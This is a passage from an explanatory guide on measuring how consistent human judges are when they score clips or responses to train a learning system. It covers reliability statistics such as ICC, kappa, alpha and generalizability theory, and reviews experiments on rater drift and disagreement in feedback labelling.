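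Which version of the ICC to use depends on the comparison. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for ranking faces and picking the highest, but that absolute agreement matters when scores have to pass a fixed mark. For the robot arm, consistency is enough for ranking clips within a session, but training also compares clips from different sessions, which requires absolute agreement. Researchers should choose the version before calculating it. The ICC has ten forms, and the guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* warn against computing every one and reporting the largest.

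### Errors in points

The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the error in one score, in the scale's own units. It is the square root of the error variance. If only noise counts as error, it is √σ²(noise). *Dutch Translation, Cultural Adaption, and Validation of the German Pelvic Floor Questionnaire* uses a stricter version that also counts shifts between occasions:

standard error = √[σ²(round) + σ²(noise)]

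Many papers instead calculate the standard error from the ICC, by multiplying the standard deviation of the scores by √(1 − ICC). The result includes shifts in the judge's scores between rounds only if the ICC is the absolute-agreement version.

The minimal detectable change is the smallest difference between two scores that random error alone would rarely produce:

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error

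The √2 is there because both scores contain error. The 1.96 gives 95 per cent confidence because a normally distributed error falls within 1.96 standard deviations of zero 95 per cent of the time.

If a judge's only fault is noise with a variance of 2.56, their standard error is 1.6 points and their minimal detectable change is about 4.4. If this judge gives a clip a 4 and later a 7, the 3-point difference could easily be noise. These values are realistic, since Zhang and colleagues found 1.585 and 4.394 for their researchers on a scale from 0 to 10.

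A change in the judge's overall severity is much easier to detect than a change in one clip's score, because noise averages out over many clips. With 54 repeated clips and the same noise, an average shift of about 0.6 points would be detectable. More repeats also make the estimate of the standard error itself more precise. If the estimate is 1.6, the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.1 to 2.9 with ten pairs of scores, and from 1.3 to 2.0 with fifty.

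The minimal detectable change can mislead when the error is systematic. For the judge who took one point off all ten clips, the stricter standard error is √0.5, or 0.71, which gives a minimal detectable change of 1.96. Each clip's one-point drop is smaller than this, so it looks like ordinary error, even though all ten scores fell by the same amount.

### Plotting the differences

A Bland–Altman plot shows that pattern, with one dot for each repeated clip. A dot's horizontal position is the average of the clip's two scores, and its vertical position is the later score minus the earlier one. One line marks the average difference, and two more mark the limits of agreement, which are 1.96 standard deviations of the differences above and below that average. About 95 per cent of dots should fall between these limits if the differences are normally distributed.

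For the ten clips, all the dots lie on a flat line at −1. The average difference and both limits are also −1, so the judge has become exactly one point stricter, with no noise in the scores.

A change in how the judge uses the scale produces a slope instead. Suppose the judge scores eleven clips 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and later scores them closer to the middle, so that a 0 becomes 2.5, a 5 stays at 5 and a 10 becomes 7.5. The correlation is 1 and the average difference is 0, so neither reveals the change. The consistency ICC is 0.80, which many researchers would call good. But in the plot, the dots fall steadily from +2.5 on the left to −2.5 on the right. Zhang and colleagues checked for such a slope in their own data and found none.

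The differences between a judge's first and second scores may also vary more in one part of the scale than in another. *Practice Effects, Test–Retest Reliability, and Minimal Detectable Change*, a study of an attention test, checks for this by correlating the absolute difference between each pair of scores with the pair's average. If the robot's judge scores hopeless attempts consistently but near misses erratically, a single standard error will be too large for the hopeless attempts and too small for the near misses.

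### When the clips become more alike

Since the ICC is a ratio, it can fall without any change in the judge. Suppose the judge with a noise variance of 2.56 scores clips that vary as much as the ten above, whose true variance is 9.17. With no shifts between sessions, the reliability is 9.17 / (9.17 + 2.56), or about 0.78. Later the arm presses the button almost every time, and the true variance drops to 1. With the same noise variance, the judge's reliability is now 1 / (1 + 2.56), or about 0.28.

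| | Varied clips | Similar clips |
|---|---|---|
| True variance | 9.17 | 1 |
| Noise variance | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Reliability | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Standard error, in points | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Minimal detectable change, in points | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Random pairs of clips ranked correctly | 85% | 68% |

The last row assumes that quality and noise are both normally distributed. It shows that the fall in reliability matters to the learner, because the scores rank fewer pairs correctly. But replacing the judge because reliability fell to 0.28 would be a mistake. The standard error is still 1.6, so the judge is as steady as before, and reliability fell because the arm succeeded.

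Conversely, having a judge rescore a few terrible clips and a few perfect ones can raise the ICC even if the judge is no more consistent. A reported ICC therefore means little without information on how widely the clips varied in quality.

### Which number to use

| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| How often does the judge repeat a score? | Exact agreement, or agreement within a stated tolerance |
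| Has the judge become stricter or more lenient? | Average difference in the Bland–Altman plot |
| Has the judge begun to bunch or stretch scores? | Slope of the Bland–Altman plot |
| How far off is a single score likely to be? | Standard error of measurement |
| Could noise explain the change in one clip's score? | Minimal detectable change |
| Can the scores tell these clips apart within a session? | Consistency ICC |
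| Can they do so across sessions? | Absolute-agreement ICC |

Correlation is not in the table because the consistency ICC answers the same question and also reacts to changes in scale use.

Many studies compare their ICC with a standard cut-off, but the cut-offs vary. *Intra-Rater and Inter-Rater Reliability Analysis of Muscle-Tone Evaluation Using a Myotonometer*, a study of children with disabilities, counts anything above 0.75 as excellent. *How much habituation is enough?* sets the cut-off for excellent at 0.9, and notes that even measurements rated excellent can differ between test and retest by 20 per cent on average, and by up to 90 per cent. Liljequist and colleagues conclude that whether a value is good enough should depend on its use.

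A reliability of 0.75 means the standard error is half the standard deviation of the scores, as *Structural and Psychometric Properties of Neck Pain Questionnaires Through Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* points out. That may be enough to separate patients with severe pain from those with mild pain. Near the end of training, though, the judge has to separate good clips from slightly better ones, and a reliability coefficient calculated on varied early clips doesn't show that they can.

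The cut-off also doesn't distinguish between errors that affect rewards differently. The judge who became one point stricter passes with 0.95, although averaging more scores from the same sessions would not remove the shift. The noisy judge fails with 0.28, but averaging nine independent scores for each clip would raise the reliability to 0.78.

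## What a second judge can and cannot check

A second judge's scores can reveal the first judge's preference for fast movement, as long as the second judge doesn't share it. A retest of the first judge cannot, because the preference affects both rounds of scores equally. Researchers report inter-rater reliability, which is how well different judges' scores for the same items agree, far more often than retests.

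### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose judges A and B each sort the same 100 clips of the robot arm into three grades.

| | B: miss | B: touch | B: press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: miss | 32 | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| A: touch | 6 | 18 | 6 | 30 |
| A: press | 2 | 6 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 32 + 18 + 22 = 72 clips. But two people who handed out grades at random, in the same proportions, would also agree sometimes. Both would choose "miss" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of clips, and "touch" and "press" for 9 per cent each, which makes 34 per cent. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the judges achieve:

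κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.72 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and negative values are worse than chance.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, although confusing a miss with a press is worse than confusing a miss with a touch. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, often the squared distance between the grades. Here that is 1 for neighbouring grades and 4 for a miss against a press:

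weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance) = 1 − 0.40 / 1.38 = 0.71

The result is higher than plain kappa because A and B seldom disagree by two grades. With squared penalties, weighted kappa also behaves much like the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation, which suits scores from 0 to 10.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

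Observed disagreement compares labels given to the same clip. Expected disagreement compares labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of clip or judge. In this table, alpha is 0.58 when all disagreements count equally and 0.71 when they are weighted by squared distance. Both values match the corresponding kappas to two decimal places.

Alpha and kappa differ more when one judge is stricter. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each judge's own totals, so a difference in severity lowers the expected agreement and gives a higher kappa for the same observed agreement. Alpha uses the pooled labels, so it doesn't adjust for this difference. Alpha can also be used with more than two judges and with missing labels.

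### When nearly every label is the same

Two judges can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa near zero, because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants can tell when to set aside a user's remembered preference. Two people checked 400 situations of the kind it uses, judging, among other things, whether each request was natural and answerable. They agreed on 97.75 per cent of the situations, but kappa was −0.010.

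One person accepted 397 requests and the other accepted 394. Their nine rejections fell on nine different requests. With those totals, chance alone would produce agreement of

0.9925 × 0.985 + 0.0075 × 0.015 = 97.77 per cent

which is slightly more than they achieved. When the same two people judged whether the preference applied, they agreed on 99.25 per cent of situations and kappa was 0.985. By design, about half of the situations called for each answer, so chance could explain much less of the agreement.

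The kappa of −0.010 reflects a real lack of overlap, since the two people never rejected the same request. Their high raw agreement shows only that both accept nearly everything. But nine rejections are too few to judge either person by. If one person's six rejections had included the other's three, raw agreement would have risen by only 1.5 points, but kappa would have risen to 0.66.

Some researchers use a free-marginal kappa instead, which sets expected agreement at one divided by the number of labels. With two labels, the same answers get 0.955 rather than −0.010. Only the definition of chance differs, so publishing the counts as well is safer. The robot's judges would run into this problem late in training, when almost every clip shows a press.

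### Another judge or another look

Kappa and alpha put all disagreement into one number. Generalizability theory divides the variance of scores among its sources. If several judges score the same clips in several sessions, the sources are:

- clips, which differ in quality
- judges, some of whom are stricter overall
- sessions, if everyone is stricter on some days
- judge × clip, the stable patterns of individual judges
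- judge × session, the changes in one judge's severity
- clip × session, if a clip looks better to everyone on some days
- the residual, which is occasion noise and anything else left over

If the same judges score every clip in the same sessions, the terms that don't involve clips raise or lower all the clips equally and don't affect their order. Leaving out clip × session, which should be small for recorded clips, the reliability of an average over J judges who each score a clip R times is

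reliability = σ²(clip) / [σ²(clip) + σ²(judge × clip) / J + σ²(residual) / (J × R)]

Peh and colleagues give the equivalent formula for test takers. Adding judges reduces both error terms, while collecting more scores from the same judge reduces only the residual.

Suppose the clip variance is 4, the judge × clip variance is 1 and the residual variance is 1.5. One score has a reliability of 4 / (4 + 1 + 1.5), or 0.62. If the aim is to learn this one judge's own view, the judge × clip variance is a stable part of that view and belongs in the numerator, so the reliability rises to (4 + 1) / 6.5, or 0.77.

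| Scores for each clip | Quality as judges in general see it | This judge's own view |
|---|---|---|
| This judge, once | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| This judge, four times | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| This judge, endlessly | 0.80 | 1 |
| Two judges, once each | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Four judges, once each | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The last two rows use two and four judges, including this one. One score from each of two judges measures quality as judges in general see it slightly better than four scores from one judge. Three extra judges barely improve the measurement of this judge's own view, because their patterns dilute this judge's pattern.

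The Spearman–Brown formula, which Peh and colleagues give for lengthening a test, is a quick way to get some of these figures. It predicts the reliability of an average of k scores from the reliability ρ of one:

kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With k = 4, the correlation between two judges (0.62) gives 0.86, and one judge's retest correlation (0.77) gives 0.93. A researcher who has only the retest figure can easily overestimate how well repeated scores measure quality, because the 0.93 describes how well they capture that judge's opinion.

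The table makes several assumptions:

- Judges' errors are unrelated to one another.
- One judge's repeats are also unrelated, which is false if the judge remembers the clip.
- Judges use the scale alike and have stable patterns of the same size.
- The judges are a random sample of the people whose common view defines quality.
- The variances are known, although in practice researchers must estimate them.

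It also leaves out changes in severity between sessions. If these changes have a variance of 1 and the clips come from different sessions, the reliability of a single score for quality falls from 0.62 to 0.53.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) analysed 120 pieces of writing by 30 students of Chinese. Adding a second human rater gave the largest gain in reliability, and a third added little. To reach a reliability of 0.8, one rater needed at least four writing tasks of each of two types, while two raters needed two of each. The estimates of how much raters differ are rough because the data included only two human raters.

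Song and colleagues also show that a rater's reliability depends on what the scores are meant to estimate. For story writing, one rater's reliability was 0.750 for scores on the task the students did, but 0.566 as a guide to how they would do on other stories. Both figures come from the same ratings and differ only in how the calculation treats differences between tasks.

### Judges who agree and are wrong

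Two judges scoring speed would agree perfectly, even if their rubric rewarded speed by mistake. For *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025), crowd workers labelled whether speakers agreed with each other. One of the researchers checked the labels by hand against the study's definition, which required agreement on substance, and found that workers often counted "mm-hm" and "yeah" as agreement. Adding more workers with the same misunderstanding would have made the wrong labels look more reliable.

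Even a correct rubric may cover too little. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Markers would probably all agree on a student's score, but the score would be weak evidence of how well the student writes. Similarly, two judges could agree perfectly on how far the arm pressed the button while both ignored the damage it was doing to the panel.

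Two judges can also drift in the same direction, and Zhang and Esposito had to assume that their two reviewers had not. If both of the robot's judges come to expect more as they watch the arm improve, they will both score more strictly while still agreeing with each other.

Training and discussion raise agreement, but not always for good reasons. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of people labelled the same posts from Myanmar, and their average agreement rose from 68.75 to 93 per cent by the fourth round. They may have come to understand the definition better, or each person may have learned how their partner would label the posts.

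Social pressure can have the same effect. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025) reprints a *Guardian* investigation of contract workers who rate Google's AI products. When two raters disagreed, they held a consensus meeting. One anonymous worker said this meant "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". This is one person's account, and Google said that the ratings don't directly affect its models. But two ratings that agree after such a meeting are no longer independent judgments.

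### Judges who disagree and are both right

Whether disagreement is an error depends on why someone is asking for judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for people who give training feedback:

- Extension: they apply the designers' own standard to new cases.
- Evidence: they report on a fact, or on what a community thinks.
- Authority: they help decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public.

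Coyne argues that agreement between judges is a sensible check when they are applying the system designers' own judgment or giving evidence about facts. It is not a suitable check when they represent the views of a population or have authority to decide, because people with different values should then give different answers.

A second judge's disagreement is a warning if the robot arm is for a factory and the first judge is standing in for its engineers, but not necessarily if the first judge is training the arm for their own kitchen.

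Retests help separate differences of opinion from noise. If neither judge closely repeats their own scores, much of the disagreement between them may be noise. If both do but still disagree with each other, the cause is probably stable, such as a difference in values or in how they read the rubric, and asking for their reasons can show which it is.

Two judges can show that opinions differ, but not how those opinions are distributed. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* criticises the assumption that every item has one right label. The Decoder reports that the research found a few raters on many items are enough to learn the majority label, but capturing the spread of opinions takes many raters on each item.

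### Choosing people by agreement

The best-known screening of this kind was for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates flagged sensitive text and compared outputs, and the researchers measured how often the candidates agreed with them, using a soft cut-off of 75 per cent for each task. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, with a soft cut-off of 6 out of 7. They then said which topics and groups they could judge, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively.

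Coyne classes this as extension, since the researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". But the screening makes later agreement harder to interpret, because people hired because they agreed with the researchers will tend to agree with one another too, whether or not the researchers were right. Coyne also describes a 2022 project at Anthropic that did not filter workers by agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

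Public information about how large developers currently screen labellers is patchy. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what they disclose, reports that Meta tested labellers for Llama 2 on its guidelines and on their reading and writing. It could not establish whether these tests applied to the people who gave preferences, and found nothing on the subject in Meta's follow-up work.

Some recent research projects test people before they start labelling, but a test evidently doesn't make contested questions easy to agree on. *HarmThoughts* (2026), which labels harmful steps in AI reasoning, accepted the 8 of 12 candidates who scored above 60 per cent. They worked in two groups, whose kappas were 0.74 and 0.80 before they discussed their disagreements. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on hate speech in German, kept 6 of 8 people after its test, but alpha was only 0.49 in the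 pilot and 0.43 in the main study. Pairs of people agreed on 56 to 69 per cent of items about contested topics and on more than 90 per cent of items about clear-cut ones.

Other projects check people while they work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) set out to collect differing preferences, so it checked for carelessness. In the training phase, 9.4 per cent of tasks had only one relevant response, and anyone who picked another was plainly not paying attention. Later, people had to explain 28 per cent of their choices in writing. In *OSReward* (2026), three people independently judged each run of an AI agent and wrote down their reasons, and more experienced reviewers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours.

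A third approach is to remove disagreement afterwards. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare each pair of AI responses on a six-step scale. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if these still differed by more than two points. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.890, which they attribute partly to this filtering.

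That figure describes the filtered dataset better than it describes the people. If five people each chose between two labels by flipping a coin, at least three would always get the same result, so keeping the three that agree best would produce perfect agreement from random labels. The effect is weaker with six steps and fewer people, but filtering still raises agreement.

Filtering can also remove real differences in values. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15 per cent of its samples because people could not agree on the better output. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of how assistants use stored preferences, kept only items on which three people were unanimous. It excluded, for example, unusual formatting that some people found more readable and others thought wrong for formal messages. Filtering this way is reasonable for a test that needs clear answers, but a reward model trained only on unanimous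 items would learn nothing about cases where people differ.

Some projects avoid the need for a common scale by using comparisons instead of absolute scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) did this, although absolute scores had worked better elsewhere, because its labels came from both people and language models, and holding them all to one standard was impractical.

### Labels made at different times

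Agreement may also depend on when people do the work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The researchers measured the time between the first and last labels for each tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Free-marginal kappa |
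|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at nearly the same time share a similar context and energy level. But the study did not assign the time gaps between people's labels at random. Long gaps were concentrated in the later batches, when the students had deadlines and exams coming up. Two of the three students were also giving longer runs of the same label, a possible sign of inattention. Agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and any of these changes could have contributed.

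The figure of 0.98 needs particular caution because the students might have talked if they were sitting together. They worked separately and could not see one another's labels in the software, but to label the same tweet within a minute, all three had to be at nearly the same point in the list. The result is a good reason to record when people give their scores, but with only three people at one university, it is not strong evidence that the time gap itself causes disagreement.

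### A second person for a sample

In a single-judge project, a second person can score just a sample. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) assigned each conversation in Nepali to one of four experts, and had two experts independently label a sample of 100 queries. Their kappa for accuracy was 0.764.

For the robot arm, a second person could score 60 clips, three from each session, in shuffled order and without seeing the judge's scores. Together with the judge's own repeats, these scores could be used to estimate how much of the judge's scoring is a stable pattern. With the variances used earlier, the judge's two scores for the same clips have a covariance of 5, which combines quality and stable pattern. The two people's scores have a covariance of 4, which comes from quality alone. The difference of 1 is the variance of the stable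 pattern, which more retests by the first judge could not separate from quality.

The sample can also show where the two people differ. If the judge scores fast clips four points higher than the second person does, and slow clips four points lower, the judge clearly favours speed more. The project team can then decide whether they want the learner to pick up that preference.

Comparing the judge's scores with a second person's may also show whether the judge's standard drifted. The second person scores early and late clips in the same sitting, so their own standard has little time to change. If the judge scored early clips higher than the second person did, and late clips lower, the judge probably became stricter. But the arm improves over the same period, so the same pattern would appear if the judge used a narrower range of scores than the second person. Comparing early and late clips of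 similar quality helps distinguish the two explanations.

When the two scores differ, the judge can look at the clip again. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* describes experiments in which people who reviewed their own marking of translations found errors they had missed, and people who reviewed someone else's marking made even more changes. But a change isn't necessarily a correction, and a judge who has seen another score is no longer independent. The project should therefore keep the original scores and use them to calculate agreement.

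A second judge who scores a small sample can detect only large problems. In *RideWay* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, two people agreed on 78.3 per cent of 23 pairs, with a kappa of 0.658 (rough 95 per cent interval 0.39 to 0.92). With 60 clips and the variances above, the estimated average difference between the robot's two judges would be accurate to about 0.6 points, and a comparison of 30 fast clips with 30 slow ones to about 1.1. That would be enough to detect the speed judge's eight-point swing. Estimating a half-point preference for smooth movement to within half a point would take about 300 clips, three-quarters of those the judge scored.

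## How consistent single judges have been in experiments

Few researchers have retested people who score robots, but one experiment is close to the case of the robot arm. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023), Yu, Aronson and colleagues asked 90 people to judge an arm that was still learning to press a button. They showed everyone the same 100 clips twice without telling them that the clips repeated.

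### A hundred clips, then the same hundred again

The judges were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Forty-five of them labelled each clip good or bad, and the other 45 scored it from 0 to 10. A clip lasted three seconds and showed one movement of the arm, four or five centimetres in some direction. Together the clips made up six attempts at the button, three of them successful. After the hundredth clip, the series started again. The job took about half an hour, so each clip came back after roughly fifteen minutes. Three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand did not notice the repetition.

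These were easy conditions for a judge. Yu and colleagues chose a simple task so that confusion would not make the scores vary, and the clips came in the same order both times.

| Format | Clips on which judges repeated themselves |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10, same score | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% |

A judge who labelled clips good or bad by flipping a coin would repeat a label 50 per cent of the time. If every label had the same chance of being a slip, a repeat rate of 76.3 per cent would imply a chance of about 14 per cent. On the scale, a judge who gave a clip a 6 usually gave it a different score a quarter of an hour later.

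Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats once they allowed a mismatch of two points on the scale. That tolerance is generous, because a rating of 5 counts as repeated if the clip later gets anything from 3 to 7, which is almost half the scale. Good-or-bad labels had no such allowance, so someone who changed a label from bad to good counted as inconsistent, while someone who crossed the middle of the scale by going from 4 to 6 counted as consistent.

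The tolerance also hides reversals. Suppose a judge scores two clips 7 and 4, then later scores them 5 and 6. Both new scores are within two points of the old ones, but the judge has changed their mind about which clip is better.

How much of the 77.7 per cent could be luck depends on how much of the scale a judge uses. Someone who picked at random from all eleven scores would land within two points 40 per cent of the time, less than the coin's 50 per cent, so by that standard the scale does rather well. But someone who picked at random from 6 to 10 would land within two points 76 per cent of the time, so 77.7 per cent would be almost no evidence of consistency in a judge who used only those scores. Some of the crowdworkers did give mostly high scores, although most used the scale in a more balanced way.

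The figures also give a rough idea of the standard error of measurement. If the differences between first and second scores followed a normal distribution, the share of exact matches would imply an error of about 1.1 points in a single score, and the share within two points would imply about 1.5. The estimates differ because judges moved 22.3 per cent of their scores by three points or more, about twice the share expected from the exact matches. Either some judges were much less steady than others, or many were fairly steady apart from occasional lapses.

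### When the average moves too

The judges' averages also changed, even though random slips should mostly cancel out over 100 clips. Yu and colleagues counted a judge as having shifted if their average moved by more than 0.5 points on the scale, or if their share of good labels moved by more than five percentage points. By this definition, 74 of the 90 judges shifted.

| Second half compared with first | Good or bad | 0 to 10 |
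|---|---|---|
| Higher | 23 | 25 |
| Lower | 10 | 16 |
| About the same | 12 | 4 |

The good-or-bad threshold is easier to exceed by chance than the scale threshold. With about 24 per cent of labels changing at random, roughly three in ten of the good-or-bad judges would exceed theirs. On the scale, noise of the size above would move the average by more than half a point for only one or two judges in a hundred. The averages of 41 of the 45 judges moved that far, so noise alone is a poor explanation for the scale group. The calculation assumes that errors on different clips are unrelated, but clips from the same attempt are not independent. A judge who changed their mind about one attempt could have changed a dozen or more scores at once.

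Yu and colleagues also tested each judge separately and corrected for the number of tests. They found a significant change in 15 of the 45 people who gave labels and 27 of the 45 who gave scores. They treated the two halves as unrelated sets of clips, which makes small shifts harder to detect.

So more than half the people who used the scale scored the same clips detectably differently within half an hour. Their scores shifted in different directions, so the group average hid much of the change. When a robot has only one judge, there is no averaging to reduce the shift in that judge's scores.

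The scale can still be useful, because it can carry information that a choice between good and bad leaves out, and that may make up for some of the extra noise. Yu and colleagues compared both kinds of feedback with three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate from it, and found no significant difference in how well the two kinds matched those quantities. They also built an algorithm, STEADY, to clean up the scores before training.

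### One research idea, 23 days apart

Anyone who trains a robot over several weeks will have gaps longer than fifteen minutes between scores. Zhang and colleagues had 63 researchers each unknowingly score one research idea twice, with a median of 23 days between the two rounds. The middle half of the gaps ran from 9 to 35 days.

The absolute-agreement ICC for overall quality was 0.59, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.35 to 0.76. The minimal detectable change was 4.4 points, so even a change in score from 4 to 8 could be noise.

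For a single judge of robot clips, the error in points is a better guide than the ICC of 0.59. Each researcher rescored only one idea, so the ICC counts differences between generous and strict researchers as reliable. Those differences raise the ICC, but they don't help one judge tell clips apart. But the repeated ideas all came from published papers and tended to score well, which narrows the range of scores and lowers the ICC. These data don't show which effect is larger. The standard error of about 1.6 points is less affected by either, and it is close to the rough figure of 1.1 to 1.5 points for the crowdworkers.

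Scores on some criteria were harder to repeat than on others. Weighted kappa was 0.63 for whether an idea was acceptable and 0.60 for originality, but only 0.28 for clarity. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the order of the criteria is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much each criterion counted towards the overall score.

Their study contains better evidence of noise than of the drift its title refers to. The average score rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant (95 per cent interval −0.12 to 1.01, p = 0.12). The changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, five times the average rise. With that much noise, the study would have needed about 200 researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise of 0.44 points.

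The result also depended on how Zhang and colleagues treated extreme values. They tried eight variants, and the rise was always between 0.31 and 0.48 points, but the p-value ranged from 0.036 to 0.226. In a separate group, 24 people rescored all seven of their ideas. Their average rose by only 0.13 points, which was not significant either.

These results don't rule out drift in individual researchers, because each researcher rescored only one idea, too few to reveal it. Each crowdworker rescored 100 clips, enough that individual shifts could show up, and those shifts went in both directions. If the researchers also drifted in both directions, the group's scores would change little on average but appear very noisy.

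### Choices repeated after three days

People don't always repeat their comparisons either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one of the answers drew on stored facts about the person. They could call either answer slightly or much better, or call the two about the same. In a small retest three days later, ten people judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

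| First choice | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

A language model had picked out pairs of answers with substantial differences, and the judges were the people the answers were for. Even so, about a third of their choices changed within three days.

Ignoring the option of calling the answers equal, a repeat rate of 68 per cent would result if each choice had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Christiano and colleagues, who trained the backflipping robot, assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random. Half of those would be right by luck, so the error rate would be 5 per cent and people would repeat about 90 per cent of their choices. That assumption may have suited their judges' more objective task, but it would be much too optimistic here.

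The study is too small to establish that people repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones, though this is plausible. The 95 per cent intervals are roughly 41 to 74 per cent for slight preferences and 60 to 84 per cent for strong ones. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people. The researchers nevertheless found slight preferences too inconsistent to use and evaluated their model only on strong ones.

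### Following a rule and reporting a reaction

The historian Pizzorno is at the other extreme. After weeks or months, he relabelled the grammar of 64 word sequences, which involved 286 separate decisions. He assigned the same part of speech 99.3 per cent of the time and attached each word to the same other word every time. His labels differed in only two sequences. In one, he treated *lapidis* ("of stone") once as a noun and once as an adjective, and both analyses are defensible.

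He had written down conventions for recurring problems like these. For example, most entries in his medieval inventories have no verb, and in those entries he always made the listed object the head of the sentence. A person who applies a rule like this does not have to remember how they judged the last case.

Pizzorno also had help that the robot's judge lacks. A language program proposed an analysis of every sentence, and he corrected it. If the program proposed the same analysis twice and he accepted it both times, he counted as agreeing with himself. By the later rounds he was changing only 14 to 18 per cent of the words and punctuation marks, so some of the consistency may come from the program.

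*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling task with no rule. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than", which has become about seven times as frequent in language-processing papers since 2019, as annoying, legitimate or unsure. The instructions told them to mark a use as annoying if it annoyed them, for whatever reason. In each batch, 40 early items came back later as hidden repeats.

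One judge repeated their own labels 76 per cent of the time and the other 84 per cent. In a later set of texts, both repeated 80 per cent. These figures are less impressive than they sound because both judges found most uses legitimate. Someone who labelled at random, in the proportions the two used for recent papers, would still repeat nearly two-thirds of their labels.

The two researchers agreed with each other less often than with themselves, on 73.6 per cent of the original items and 68.8 per cent of the later ones. Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that they differed mostly in taste. Both researchers also showed signs of drift. The first reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and the share of uses in 2026 papers that they found annoying rose from 11.5 per cent in the original set to 17.9 per cent in the later one. The second researcher's share fell from 8.3 to 5.0 per cent.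 The later set contained different sentences, which may explain part of either change.

An expert on medieval Latin and a crowdworker differ in many ways besides the task, so comparing them proves little about rules. Shvets's comparison is cleaner, although it involves only one person. The expert who relabelled the Sumerian myths did so three times for each myth, each time deciding where each episode began and which of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption", it served.

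| Myth | Kappa for where episodes begin | Kappa for their function |
|---|---|---|
| Inanna and Enki | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Inanna's Descent | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Gudea | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The person, the texts and the gaps were the same, so the difference must come from the question. The expert had invented the seven labels, so they were not unfamiliar, but they had no definitions. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same function one step earlier or later than before. The expert seems to have had a similar story in mind each time but been unsure where one stage ended and the next began. A judge of the robot arm could have the same trouble deciding when "approaching the button" becomes "touching it".

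### Is there always a judgment to repeat?

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always have opinions to report. In PRISM, a dataset of scores that people gave to AI systems' replies, they found that one person had scored the same exchange three times. The user's message was "Hello", the reply was "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the scores were 10, 50 and 100. The changed scores described so far could come from a judge who has an opinion and reports it imprecisely, but that is hard to believe in this case.

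Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four categories, which they applied to 44 cases where one person had given the same reply two very different scores.

| Category | What is behind the score | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task requires an answer | The greeting: 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 |
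| Measurement artifact | Confusion, misreading or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, although it may not be firm yet | A reply that agreed with a political statement: 63, 85 | 1 |

The categories call for different treatment. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences, fix the task where it causes artifacts, and train without reservation only on genuine preferences.

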